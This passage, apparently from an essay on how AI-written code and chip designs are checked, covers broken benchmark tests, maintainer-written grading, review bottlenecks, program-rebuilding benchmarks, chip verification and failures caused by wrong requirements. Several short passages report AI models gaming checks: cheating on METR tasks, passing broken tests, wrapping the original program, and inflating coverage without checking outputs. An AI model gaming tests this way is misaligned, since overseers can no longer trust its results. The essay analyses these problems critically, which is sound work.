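The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the tests may have accepted bad work. We can't determine which from the score alone.

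Cheating has made some other recent scores hard to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

Borrowed tests cost more than they appear to. Teams of engineers needed several rounds of review to find their flaws, and the building cost should include that work even though it came late. Once models have memorised the answers, someone also has to pay for a new set.

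### Writing a maintainer's judgment into a check

One response is to do that work at the start. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The benchmark is meant to grade whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

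The maintainers don't read the agents' work. They write down in advance what they would look for, and software applies it, so this is still an outcome check in the sense used here. Ordinary tests cover behaviour. Other criteria go after what ordinary tests miss:

- To see whether the agent's own tests are any good, the grader runs them on the old, faulty code, where they should fail.
- Limits on which files the agent may touch, and on how many lines it may change, catch unnecessary rewriting.
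- An AI model adapts the tests to the agent's choice of names and wording, so that a good fix doesn't fail for the kind of reason that `get_annotation` caused.
- An AI model also reads the change and grades its style and design against written instructions.

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A change that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the other criteria it meets and their weights.

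Lu and colleagues give an example of an agent's code that works but has a serious flaw. The task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning a program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first line of these warnings will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker. Tests of the program's current behaviour can't detect the problem, because that behaviour is still correct.

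Taking 40 hours to build a task makes sense only when the task is used for many attempts. If eight models each try it five times, the maintainer's work comes to about one hour per attempt.

Lu and colleagues looked for flaws in their own criteria. For each task, the maintainer acted as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to get a bad solution accepted, then wrote an unusual but valid solution to check that it wouldn't be rejected. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than on SWE-bench Pro, although they describe the figure in one place as false passes and in another as errors of both kinds. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't memorise them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to test the claim. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about an updated version, labels it "Not enough info".

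Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark on 27 October. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1, and there are 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For instance, if the description reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighbouring code, the agent should find and fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

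These scores show that the best models of late 2026 still often miss something a maintainer would want, even when the maintainer has stated the project's general rules. The scores don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would merge. A change can clear every blocker and still lose points for style, so the share that clears them all is at least as high as the score and probably higher. We also can't compare the scores directly with METR's results, because these tasks are harder and the "maintainer" is a set of written criteria.

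Cognition also found faults in the human work. In 80% of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers noticed a case that the original developer had missed. In one task, an AI agent auditing the benchmark found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project. A maintainer's approval is a stricter standard than a set of tests, but it can also produce false passes.

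### More changes than people can read

Outside benchmarks, somebody has to decide what to do with the code that agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The additional changes were larger than before, so developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the increase.

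Each reviewer had twice as many changes to review, so reviewers had to spend more hours, read a smaller fraction of the changes, or read each one faster. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did.

The share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is moderately encouraging for automated review. But developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and the untidy code that METR's maintainers complained about can stay in a project for years without causing a visible failure. He et al. themselves treat the number of merged changes as a proxy for productivity.

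In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to the software that people receive. They matched more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps did not increase.

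The authors explain the drop-off with a model in which each stage of the work combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other, and at zero it can't do so at all. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of one stage is

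Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the material from the previous stage and H is human effort. Set both to 1, and Y is 1. Doubling A raises Y to 1.21. Multiplying A by ten raises it to 1.26, and no further increase in A would get it past that figure. Human effort caps the gain from each stage, and the losses accumulate from one stage to the next.

This fits the idea that reading has become the bottleneck but doesn't prove it. The human effort in the model includes deciding what to build and preparing a release, as well as checking code. Developers can also put more into each release, so counting releases could understate the gain. Flat usage in the app stores could mean that the new apps are poor or that users haven't found them yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and they had no direct measure of software quality.

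### Rebuilding a program that already exists

Tests work much better when the task is to reproduce something. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original from the command line to study its behavior (Import AI, 2026). The agent's version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a large set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. The 25 target programs include compression tools, programming-language interpreters and software for biologists.

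The original program solves several of the problems with borrowed tests. It gives the right answer for any input, so a person who wants another thousand tests only has to think up inputs. Hidden tests can't depend on something the agent had no way of knowing, because the agent could have tried the same input on the original. Building the tests takes little work, even for large programs, because somebody else already did the hard part by writing the original.

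Tests make it possible to check very long tasks with little effort. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. On one of the largest tasks, a model worked for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

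The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The one failure involved a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI counts the result as nearly perfect, although it doesn't strictly meet the benchmark's standard. When the benchmark was released, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder, and every model failed the most complex programs. The benchmark's developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs.

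Memorisation may have helped here too, since the original programs are open-source and the models had probably seen many of them in training. But Epoch AI screened for this and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some they had memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

Even with a complete reference, tests cover only a sample of what a program can do. If the copy passes 2,000 hidden tests drawn at random from real uses of the program, we can be 95% confident that it goes wrong in fewer than about one use in 670. That is good enough for many purposes, though perhaps not for software that runs a thousand times a day, and the figure no longer holds if real use differs from the tests.

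Comparing outputs also doesn't show how the copy produces them. A two-line script that passes each request to the original program would match it perfectly. *ProgramBench* (2026), a similar benchmark, therefore explicitly forbids wrapping or copying the original, and searching the internet for its source code. A copy that obeys these rules can still be badly written. If people are going to maintain it, somebody has to read those thousands of lines or accept the risk of not reading them.

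Some commercial work has much the same structure. A company that moves an old system to a new programming language can run both versions on the same data and compare the results. Work to speed up a program can be checked the same way, with a timer added. Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a replacement for part of a Python library that gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. In all these cases the old program defines the correct output, including any bugs its users have grown used to. An agent that adds a new command to gotree has no original to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what the command should do before anyone can write a test.

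## Chip designs checked by simulation and formal tools

Engineers write chip designs in a language that a simulator can run, so they can test a design before it is manufactured. Formal tools can also prove facts about the design. Even so, engineers in a 2026 industry survey said verification takes about half of project time. A chip can behave in far more ways than anyone can test, and a mistake in a finished chip is very expensive.

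### From specification to silicon

A chip might include a buffer that holds up to eight messages on their way from one circuit to another. Its specification requires it to deliver every message it accepts exactly once, in order. An engineer writes the design in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which defines what each of the circuit's small memory cells, called registers, will hold after the next clock tick, given the registers' current contents and the inputs.

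A simulator runs the RTL one clock cycle at a time. Engineers write a testbench, a program that sends messages into the design and compares its output with a separate model of correct behaviour. The testbench usually picks inputs at random, within constraints that keep them legal and make awkward situations common. For example, the constraints might make messages arrive for a time faster than they leave, so that the buffer often fills up.

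To decide when they have simulated enough, the engineers list situations that the tests must reach. The buffer's list might include an empty buffer, a full buffer, and one message arriving in the same cycle as another leaves. Coverage is the share of the list that the tests have reached. Teams aim for close to 100% and write extra tests for situations the random inputs miss.

Formal property checking needs no test inputs. An engineer writes a property, such as "every accepted message comes out exactly once", and a tool searches mathematically for any sequence of inputs that violates it. The tool may prove that no such sequence exists, or find a counterexample that the engineer can replay in the simulator. It may also run out of time or memory before doing either.

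Other software then translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, and an equivalence checker proves that the gates compute the same thing as the RTL. This works even for very large designs, because the checker pairs up the registers in the two versions and compares only the logic between them. The RTL is a complete reference, much like the original program in MirrorCode, but the checker proves that the two versions match instead of comparing a sample of their outputs.

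Simulators are too slow to run much real software on a whole chip, so teams also load the design into an emulator, a large machine whose reprogrammable hardware imitates the chip. Synopsys (2026), which sells chip-design tools, describes emulation models of up to 20 billion gates for AMD's MI455X graphics chip. AMD also used simulation and formal checking on the same chip.

Finally, a factory makes the first real chips, known as first silicon. If they have a serious fault, the company may have to correct the design and make the chips again, which is called a respin. On the most advanced manufacturing processes, a respin takes months and can cost tens of millions of dollars.

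### Too many cases to try

A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. An adder is one of the simplest parts of a processor, because its output depends only on its current inputs. Most circuits also have registers, so their output depends on earlier inputs too. A circuit with 300 one-bit registers has up to 2³⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a modern chip has many millions of registers.

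Simulation is also slow. Simulating one second of a 1 GHz chip's operation takes about 12 days at 1,000 cycles a second, a plausible speed for a large chip. An emulator that runs a million cycles a second takes about 17 minutes.

Suppose a chip contains a 40-bit counter that goes up by one every cycle, and the chip crashes when the counter passes its maximum and returns to zero. The finished 1 GHz chip will crash after 18 minutes. The emulator would take 13 days to get there, and the simulator 35 years. An engineer who suspects the problem can start the counter just below its maximum and see the crash almost immediately, but it is hard to think of the problem in the first place.

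Coverage has the same weakness. Suppose a fault makes the message buffer accept a new message without storing it, but only when the buffer is full and another message leaves in the same cycle. The tests may fill the buffer thousands of times and often have messages arrive and leave in the same cycle, but never while the buffer is full. Every item on the list has still occurred, so coverage is 100%.

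The engineers could add this combination to the list, but they can't add every combination. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million full combinations. Full coverage means only that the tests reached every listed case. An expert has to read the list alongside the specification and the design to judge whether it is complete enough. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the testbench checked the result. A test that triggers the buffer's fault but never compares the output gets the same coverage as one that catches it.

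A formal tool could find the buffer's fault without anyone thinking of the combination, because it covers every possible sequence of inputs without having to try them one by one. For example, a simple 32-bit adder consists of 32 identical stages, each of which adds two bits and a carry, like one column of an addition on paper. Each stage has only eight possible inputs. The whole adder is correct if every stage handles all eight correctly and passes its carry to the next, so there are 256 cases to check instead of 2⁶⁴.

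Many circuits don't divide up so neatly. Randal Bryant, a computer scientist, proved in 1991 that for multipliers, the size of one standard circuit representation used in formal tools grows exponentially with the number of bits. Registers also make proofs harder, since each extra bit of memory can double the number of states. When a full proof isn't feasible, engineers may settle for a bounded one, which covers every sequence of inputs but only for, say, the first 100 cycles after the chip starts, too few to reach the crash of the 40-bit counter.

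Formal tools can replace simulation on designs within their capacity. Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported in 2009 that they had dropped coverage-driven testing entirely for the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions, and relied mainly on formal verification. The work took about 20 person-years, so it wasn't cheap, even though computers ran the proofs.

A complete proof can still pass a faulty design, because formal tools need assumptions about which inputs are possible. If an engineer assumes that no message arrives while the buffer is full, the tool skips the one situation in which the buffer fails, and the proof succeeds. The faulty definition of polynomials with odd coefficients caused a similar problem in Lean. In both cases, someone has to read what the proof takes as given to notice the error.

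### The Wilson Research Group surveys

Much of the evidence on what this checking costs comes from two-yearly surveys by the Wilson Research Group. Siemens commissions them, designs the questions and analyses the answers. It sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the industry needs better ones. However, the 2024 survey left out Siemens' own customer list, according to Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, which is published on Siemens' training site.

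The latest edition, Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, had 604 participants. 320 of them worked on ordinary chips with fixed circuits, and 284 worked on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Participants working on fixed chips reported that verification took 49% of project time on average.

Staffing suggests an even larger share. Siemens' *Part 8*, one of a series of posts about the 2022 survey, reports about one verification engineer for every design engineer at the peak of a project, and sometimes five for every design engineer on processors. Design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification, so with equal numbers of each, verification would take about three quarters of the engineers' time. From 2007 to 2022, the number of design engineers on an average project grew by 2.7% a year, to about 1.5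 times its 2007 level, while the number of verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year, to about 2.5 times.

*Verification is eating the schedule*, a post by Sigasi, another toolmaker, reports that verification engineers spent 47% of their time on debugging in the 2024 survey, more than on anything else. When a simulation fails, an engineer has to find out why, perhaps by tracing a wrong output back through thousands of cycles. The fault may be in the design, but it may also be in the testbench or the model of correct behaviour, in which case the check has produced a false rejection. The formula for the effort of checking an attempt leaves out most of this work, because it covers reaching a verdict but not explaining it. The share of time spent on "verification" therefore includes a lot of diagnosis that other fields would count as repair.

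Despite this effort, few first chips are good enough to go into production:

| Survey | First silicon went into production | Projects behind schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical average | about 30% | about two thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that in 2024 Wilson stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a company that supplies qualified participants, so figures from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. The 2024 report itself, however, describes a sample drawn from industry lists. The 2024 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare. A 5% success rate among 320 people is only about 16 people, but the margin of error is two or three points, too small to explain a fall from 14.4%.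 A change in who took part could explain some of it. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports increased participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify.

A respin also doesn't always mean that verification missed something. Siemens' *Part 12* reports that logic errors were the leading cause in 2022 and that most came from design mistakes, though changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications were a common complaint. But nearly half of designs with under a million gates needed a respin because of their analog circuits, which digital simulators and formal tools don't model well. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that problems with manufacturing yield, reliability, safety and security were increasing in 2024. A Synopsys executive says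 in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who leads the study, doesn't think the 2026 results support any single explanation. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), he points to chips that combine many processors with their own software, where interactions between the parts can cause more faults. Verification Academy says the finished product can fail even when every block of such a chip is correct, with full coverage and proved properties.

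### The price of a miss

In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, noticed that his computer's Pentium processor was getting some divisions wrong. For example, dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. The chip used a lookup table for division, and five entries in the table contained 0 instead of 2.

Intel estimated that its Pentium would get one random division in 9 billion wrong. A division could take about 40 clock cycles, so a simulator running the chip at 1,000 cycles a second would have needed more than 11 years, on average, to hit a wrong answer. A real 60 MHz Pentium would need less than two hours. Intel's engineers had found the fault a few months before Nicely published it, but the chip was already on sale. The table had only about 2,000 cells, so a program could have compared every cell with the correct value in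 well under a second, but as with the 40-bit counter, someone had to think of the check.

Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry, it offered them to everyone and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

A software company can often send customers a corrected program within days. A chipmaker can sometimes work around a fault with new firmware, but it can't change the circuits in a chip it has sold. This can justify checking a chip design for much longer than a program, even with the same tools. Suppose a design has a serious fault, and each month of checking costs $1 million and halves the chance that the fault remains. If missing the fault would cost $50 million, the first month reduces the expected loss by $25 million, the fifth by about $1.6 million and the sixth by about $0.8 million. The company should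 stop after five months, with a 3% chance that the fault is still there. If missing it would cost only $3 million, the second month would cost more than it saves, so the company should stop after one month and accept a 50% chance.

The first company spends five times as much on verification as the second, but its tools are no worse, so high spending alone is not a sign of weak tools.

FPGAs complicate this explanation. Engineers can correct an FPGA's circuits after sale, yet participants in the 2026 survey said FPGA projects spend 51% of their time on verification, slightly more than fixed-chip projects. Perhaps some FPGA faults are also expensive. Sigasi notes that fixing one in an aircraft, for example, can mean going through approval again. The share of time also doesn't account for team size. But the two shares are so close that the cost of a missed bug probably isn't the main reason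 verification takes half the time. Much of the reason must be that checking is hard. Even with that much verification, 98% of FPGA participants reported at least one non-trivial bug that reached production.

### AI agents in chip design

AI agents have had their clearest successes in improving existing circuits. The old circuit is a reference for what the new one should do, and design software can measure the new circuit's area and estimate its speed and power consumption, which are together called PPA (power, performance and area). An agent can rewrite some RTL, test whether it still behaves the same, and keep the change if the PPA improves. It can repeat this many times without anyone reading the rejected attempts.

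In *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described using its models this way on its own AI chip, Jalapeño, and on AMD's designs. OpenAI (2026) had earlier announced that its models helped take Jalapeño, which it developed with Broadcom, from design to production in nine months. The company began using GPT-4o on the chip in early 2025, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the area of the basic logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit and about 10% in the matrix multiplication unit. Tests on the manufactured chips confirmed the improvements.

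One of the redesigned multipliers takes up about 15% less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. The change in timing makes the new circuit harder to check. The registers in the two versions no longer correspond, so an ordinary equivalence checker can't compare the logic between them. Engineers need a tool that allows for results arriving at different times, and such tools can only handle smaller circuits.

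OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important modules in a flagship AMD graphics chip that engineers had already optimised heavily. The power, performance and area (PPA) of some modules improved by up to 14%. OpenAI says this is about a year of normal progress, made in less than five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and put others into the files for future versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage improvements in parts of its next flagship processor. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) applies the figure to the whole design in its title, but 14% was the best result for individual modules, so the whole chip probably gained less.

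Respins are expensive, so AMD's decision to manufacture some of these changes is good evidence that its engineers trust them. It is also better evidence than most benchmarks offer. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (2026) reports that earlier benchmarks mainly tested whether AI-written RTL had correct syntax. The paper's own benchmark measures improvements in power, performance and area, but on only 36 handmade designs.

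OpenAI also had an AI model design a processor core from a specification, which is harder to check because there is no old circuit to compare it with. The core uses RISC-V, a public standard that defines the instructions a processor must carry out. RISC-V has an official reference model that executes them, so engineers can run the same program on the reference model and the new core and compare the results. For most new designs, somebody has to write such a reference model first and may misread the specification.

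Engineers also use AI for verification. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 Wilson survey used it beyond trials, mostly for debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage. Only 9% described it as broadly integrated into their work. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the 82.8% figure doesn't mean that most teams have agents. Toolmakers expect agents to become more common. In September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI on a chip-design model called GPT-Synopsys.

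Coverage is a tempting target for such models because it is a number they can improve. EconoTimes' *Synopsys Says Nemotron Model Delivered 11X Token Efficiency in Chip Verification* (2026) reports that a model Synopsys trained with Nvidia beat an unnamed leading model by 11% on a measure of coverage. This could save engineers a lot of tedious work. But a model can raise coverage by reaching more of the listed cases without checking any of the design's outputs, and it gets no credit for noticing a case missing from the list. If one model writes both the design and the testbench, it may misunderstand the specification the same way in both, and the tests will then pass despite the error. Chip companies commonly give the two jobs to different engineers for this reason.

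*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, would like to ask an AI model for a new graphics chip and go skiing for a couple of days while it works. In two days, a simulator running at 1,000 cycles a second would cover about a sixth of a second of a 1 GHz chip's operation, and an emulator running at a million cycles a second would cover about three minutes. Nvidia could run thousands of short tests in parallel, but it can't split up a single long run in which each cycle depends on the one before.

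## Software that meets its specification and still fails

An equivalence checker or a test suite compares new work with something people have already built or written down. The work can match it and still be wrong for its purpose. Suppose a program that merges customer records is specified to treat two records with the same email address as one customer. The program follows this rule and passes all 200 of its tests. It then merges the records of a married couple who share an email address, and the wife's invoices go to her husband.

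Barry Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984) distinguishes verification from validation. In the wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* attributes to him, the verification question is "am I building the product right?" and the validation question is "am I building the right product?" The merging program passes verification but fails validation. A computer can often do the verification, because it can compare the work with a specification. Validation requires somebody who knows what the product is for or watches it in use. The same gap exists in mathematics, where Lean can accept a flawless proof of a theorem that nobody meant to state.

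### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to "specification and design errors" in the software of the inertial reference system, which tracks the rocket's orientation and movement.

The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One part of it aligned the unit before launch, while the rocket stood still. Steve Easterbrook (2005), a computer scientist, explains in his lecture slides why this part kept running for 40 seconds longer than it seemed to need: the countdown might stop in its last few seconds and then resume. Ariane 5 had no use for the alignment after lift-off, but its engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked. The failure then went like this:

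1. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit integer in which the program tried to store it. Such an integer can't exceed 32,767.
2. The program had no protection against this error. An analysis for Ariane 4 had found that the number could never get so large, and the programmers wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80%.
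3. The unit shut itself down. Its specification required this after any such error, because the designers expected errors to come from random hardware faults, which a backup unit would not share.
4. The backup ran the same software and had already failed in the same way, a fraction of a second earlier.
5. The main unit sent out an error report, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered sideways and broke up.

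The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that the supplier had followed its specification. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the software could meet every requirement and still be unfit for the rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the software on the ground with data from the real flight, and it failed in the same way. An outcome check could therefore have caught the error before launch, for a tiny fraction of the price of a rocket. Nobody ran one with the right trajectory because it wasn't required.

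### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, shortly before it was due to land. The lander sent no data during the descent, so nobody can be certain what happened. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the investigators considered several failures plausible, including a loss of control and a landing site too rough for the design. They thought the most likely explanation was that the software had switched off the engines too early. The main investigation is the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) by the Special Review Board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA.

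Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the ground. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two consecutive signals from any one of them as a landing. But the legs unfolded while the lander was still more than a kilometre up, and the jolt could produce a false signal long enough to count. According to Dr. Dobb's, engineers had foreseen this danger. The requirements for the whole spacecraft therefore prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground.

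The programmers worked from a separate, more detailed document. It required the program to read the sensors throughout the descent and to be able to do so without triggering a shutdown. It didn't mention false signals or require the program to discard earlier readings. The program could therefore record a landing when the legs unfolded and keep that record. Once the program was later ready to act on a landing, the saved record would cause it to cut the engines. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* puts the engine cutoff at a height of about 130 feet and the impact speed at about 50 mph.

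Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) attributes the loss to missing code and inadequate testing. One line clearing the old sensor reading would have been enough to prevent it, but the programmers had no requirement to write that line. Engineers tested the legs unfolding, but a wiring mistake kept the sensors from registering anything. After correcting the wiring, they retested the sensors without unfolding the legs again.

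No one had written the requirement that would have saved Ariane 5. The lander's spacecraft specification did include the needed requirement, but engineers had not fully carried it into the software specification. The lander's software would thus have passed verification against its own specification and failed it against the spacecraft's, so whether an error counts as a verification or validation problem can depend on which document the checker uses.

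### Where serious errors come from

Two famous accidents don't show how common such errors are. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined software errors that engineers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft during integration and system testing. She classed 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related. For each one, she identified the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

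The most common faults, 52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo, were behavioural, meaning the software performed a required function incorrectly. In other cases the programmers had left out a necessary operation, often a check on whether incoming data was reasonable, or had used a wrong value in a condition or limit. The remaining faults were in interfaces, where the software exchanged information with the rest of the spacecraft.

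Lutz traced the great majority of the interface faults to poor communication between teams, such as programmers and systems engineers. The main cause of the other faults was that people had failed to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing.

Several other studies found a similar pattern. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) covered about 700 errors in four commercial products and found four main causes, all misunderstandings of an interface or of what the software was supposed to do. NASA (2013) published an engineer's account of a review in which most of 130 root causes came from inadequate understanding of a function or interface, not from coding errors. *Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) found that the errors still present when software is in use are mostly omitted logic, where the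 code is simpler than the problem requires.

These studies mostly cover errors found late or judged serious. Programmers usually test each part of a program before combining the parts, so they had probably removed many ordinary coding mistakes before the errors Lutz studied were found. We can't tell from her results what share of all mistakes involve requirements.

Other ways of counting give lower shares. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski read 326 reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, which NASA launched in 2003, and found that 65 (20%) involved a new or misunderstood requirement. So did 25 (13%) of 189 critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. But staff wrote these reports about anything that surprised them, whether or not the software was at fault. For 22 of the 65 reports from testing, the software had behaved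 as required and nobody changed anything. For example, one tester expected a component to reject commands sent to it while it was off, but it carried them out when it restarted, as its requirements specified. The tester had misunderstood the specification, so the report was a false rejection.

Lutz and Mikulski also cite a study by Lauesen and Vinter of 200 defect reports from a few months after a product's release. About half involved requirements, and the most common problem was that a requirement was missing.

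*Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2016) provides the best evidence on the other side. It analyses about 2,500 problem reports from a NASA mission with millions of lines of code. Coding faults caused almost half of the safety-critical failures and 53% of the failures found in orbit. Requirements faults made up a smaller share of the problems found in orbit than of those found earlier, whereas we'd expect a larger share if tests mainly removed coding faults.

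A likely reason is that this mission had people and tools examining the work as well as running tests. This analysis found almost half of the problems, while testing found 38%, and it did better than testing on every type of fault except coding. A project with strong checks on its requirements may well be left with coding errors. The sample also matters because it includes only problems reported as departures from requirements, so it could leave out software that met a wrong requirement, as Ariane 5's did. Even so, 39% of the reports led to changes in the requirements but not the code, and another 14% led to changes in both.

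Leveson, who studied spacecraft accidents, complained that in several accident reports, investigators implicated the software but never looked into how it was developed.

### Does a late fix cost 100 times more?

People often justify careful work on requirements by saying that a mistake costs 100 times more to fix after delivery, and they usually cite Boehm. In 2001, he and Victor Basili put the ratio at about 100 for large systems but nearer five for small, non-critical ones. O'Reilly's *Phase 2*, an account of a survey of design and coding faults, offers some support. In a company's internal data, faults cost significantly less to find before the parts of a system were combined than in laboratory testing afterwards.

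Tim Menzies and colleagues found much less support in 2016, when they examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Issues did not consistently take more effort to resolve when developers got to them later. Even where late fixes do take more work, the delay may not be the reason, because the errors that survive longest may be ones that would have been harder to fix at any time.

The 100-to-1 claim also tends to mix the cost of repairing an error with the cost of the failure it causes. Protecting Ariane 5's conversion would have taken a few lines of code before or after the launch. The error was expensive because it destroyed the rocket and the four satellites on board. A universal multiplier is therefore doubtful, but a company can still lose a great deal if it discovers a wrong requirement only after the software is in use.

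### A larger share of what remains

Suppose a program starts with 80 implementation errors, where the code doesn't match the specification, and 20 requirements errors, where the specification is wrong or incomplete. Tests based on the specification can reveal only the implementation errors.

| Implementation errors the tests remove | Implementation errors left | Requirements errors left | Requirements errors as a share of the rest |
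| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 90% | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 20 | 96% |

If a program has 100 errors, 20 in its requirements and 80 in its implementation, removing 90% of the implementation errors leaves 28 errors in total. The program is much better, but requirements errors now make up 71% of what remains, up from 20%. Further testing would help little, because removing 99% of the implementation errors instead of 90% would eliminate only about seven more, while halving the requirements errors would eliminate ten.

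AI that writes better code would have the same effect as better tests. If people also used it for more tasks where the specification is the weak point, they would increasingly find that they had specified the wrong thing, even though the software did exactly what they asked.

Longer tasks could also cause more requirements errors. Instructions always leave some choices open, such as what the merging program should do when two records give different birthdays. Suppose an agent guesses the customer's wishes correctly 95% of the time. In a small job with two open choices, it gets both right about 90% of the time. In a large job with 100, it gets five wrong on average and has a 0.6% chance of getting them all right. To make no more mistakes on the large job than on the small one, it would have to guess right 99.9% of the time. The choices also affect one another, since an early wrong guess about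 what counts as a customer can affect everything built on it.

A fast agent may also have fewer chances to ask the client questions. An engineer who spends several weeks on a program will usually show the client unfinished work along the way and hear about things the client forgot to mention. Claude Opus 4.7 had the original program to consult when it rebuilt gotree in 14 hours, but an agent working that fast for a client could finish before the client was back at their desk.

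This argument depends on AI improving more at writing code than at working out what people want. If it improves equally at both, the share of requirements errors needn't grow.

### What the experiments on agents found

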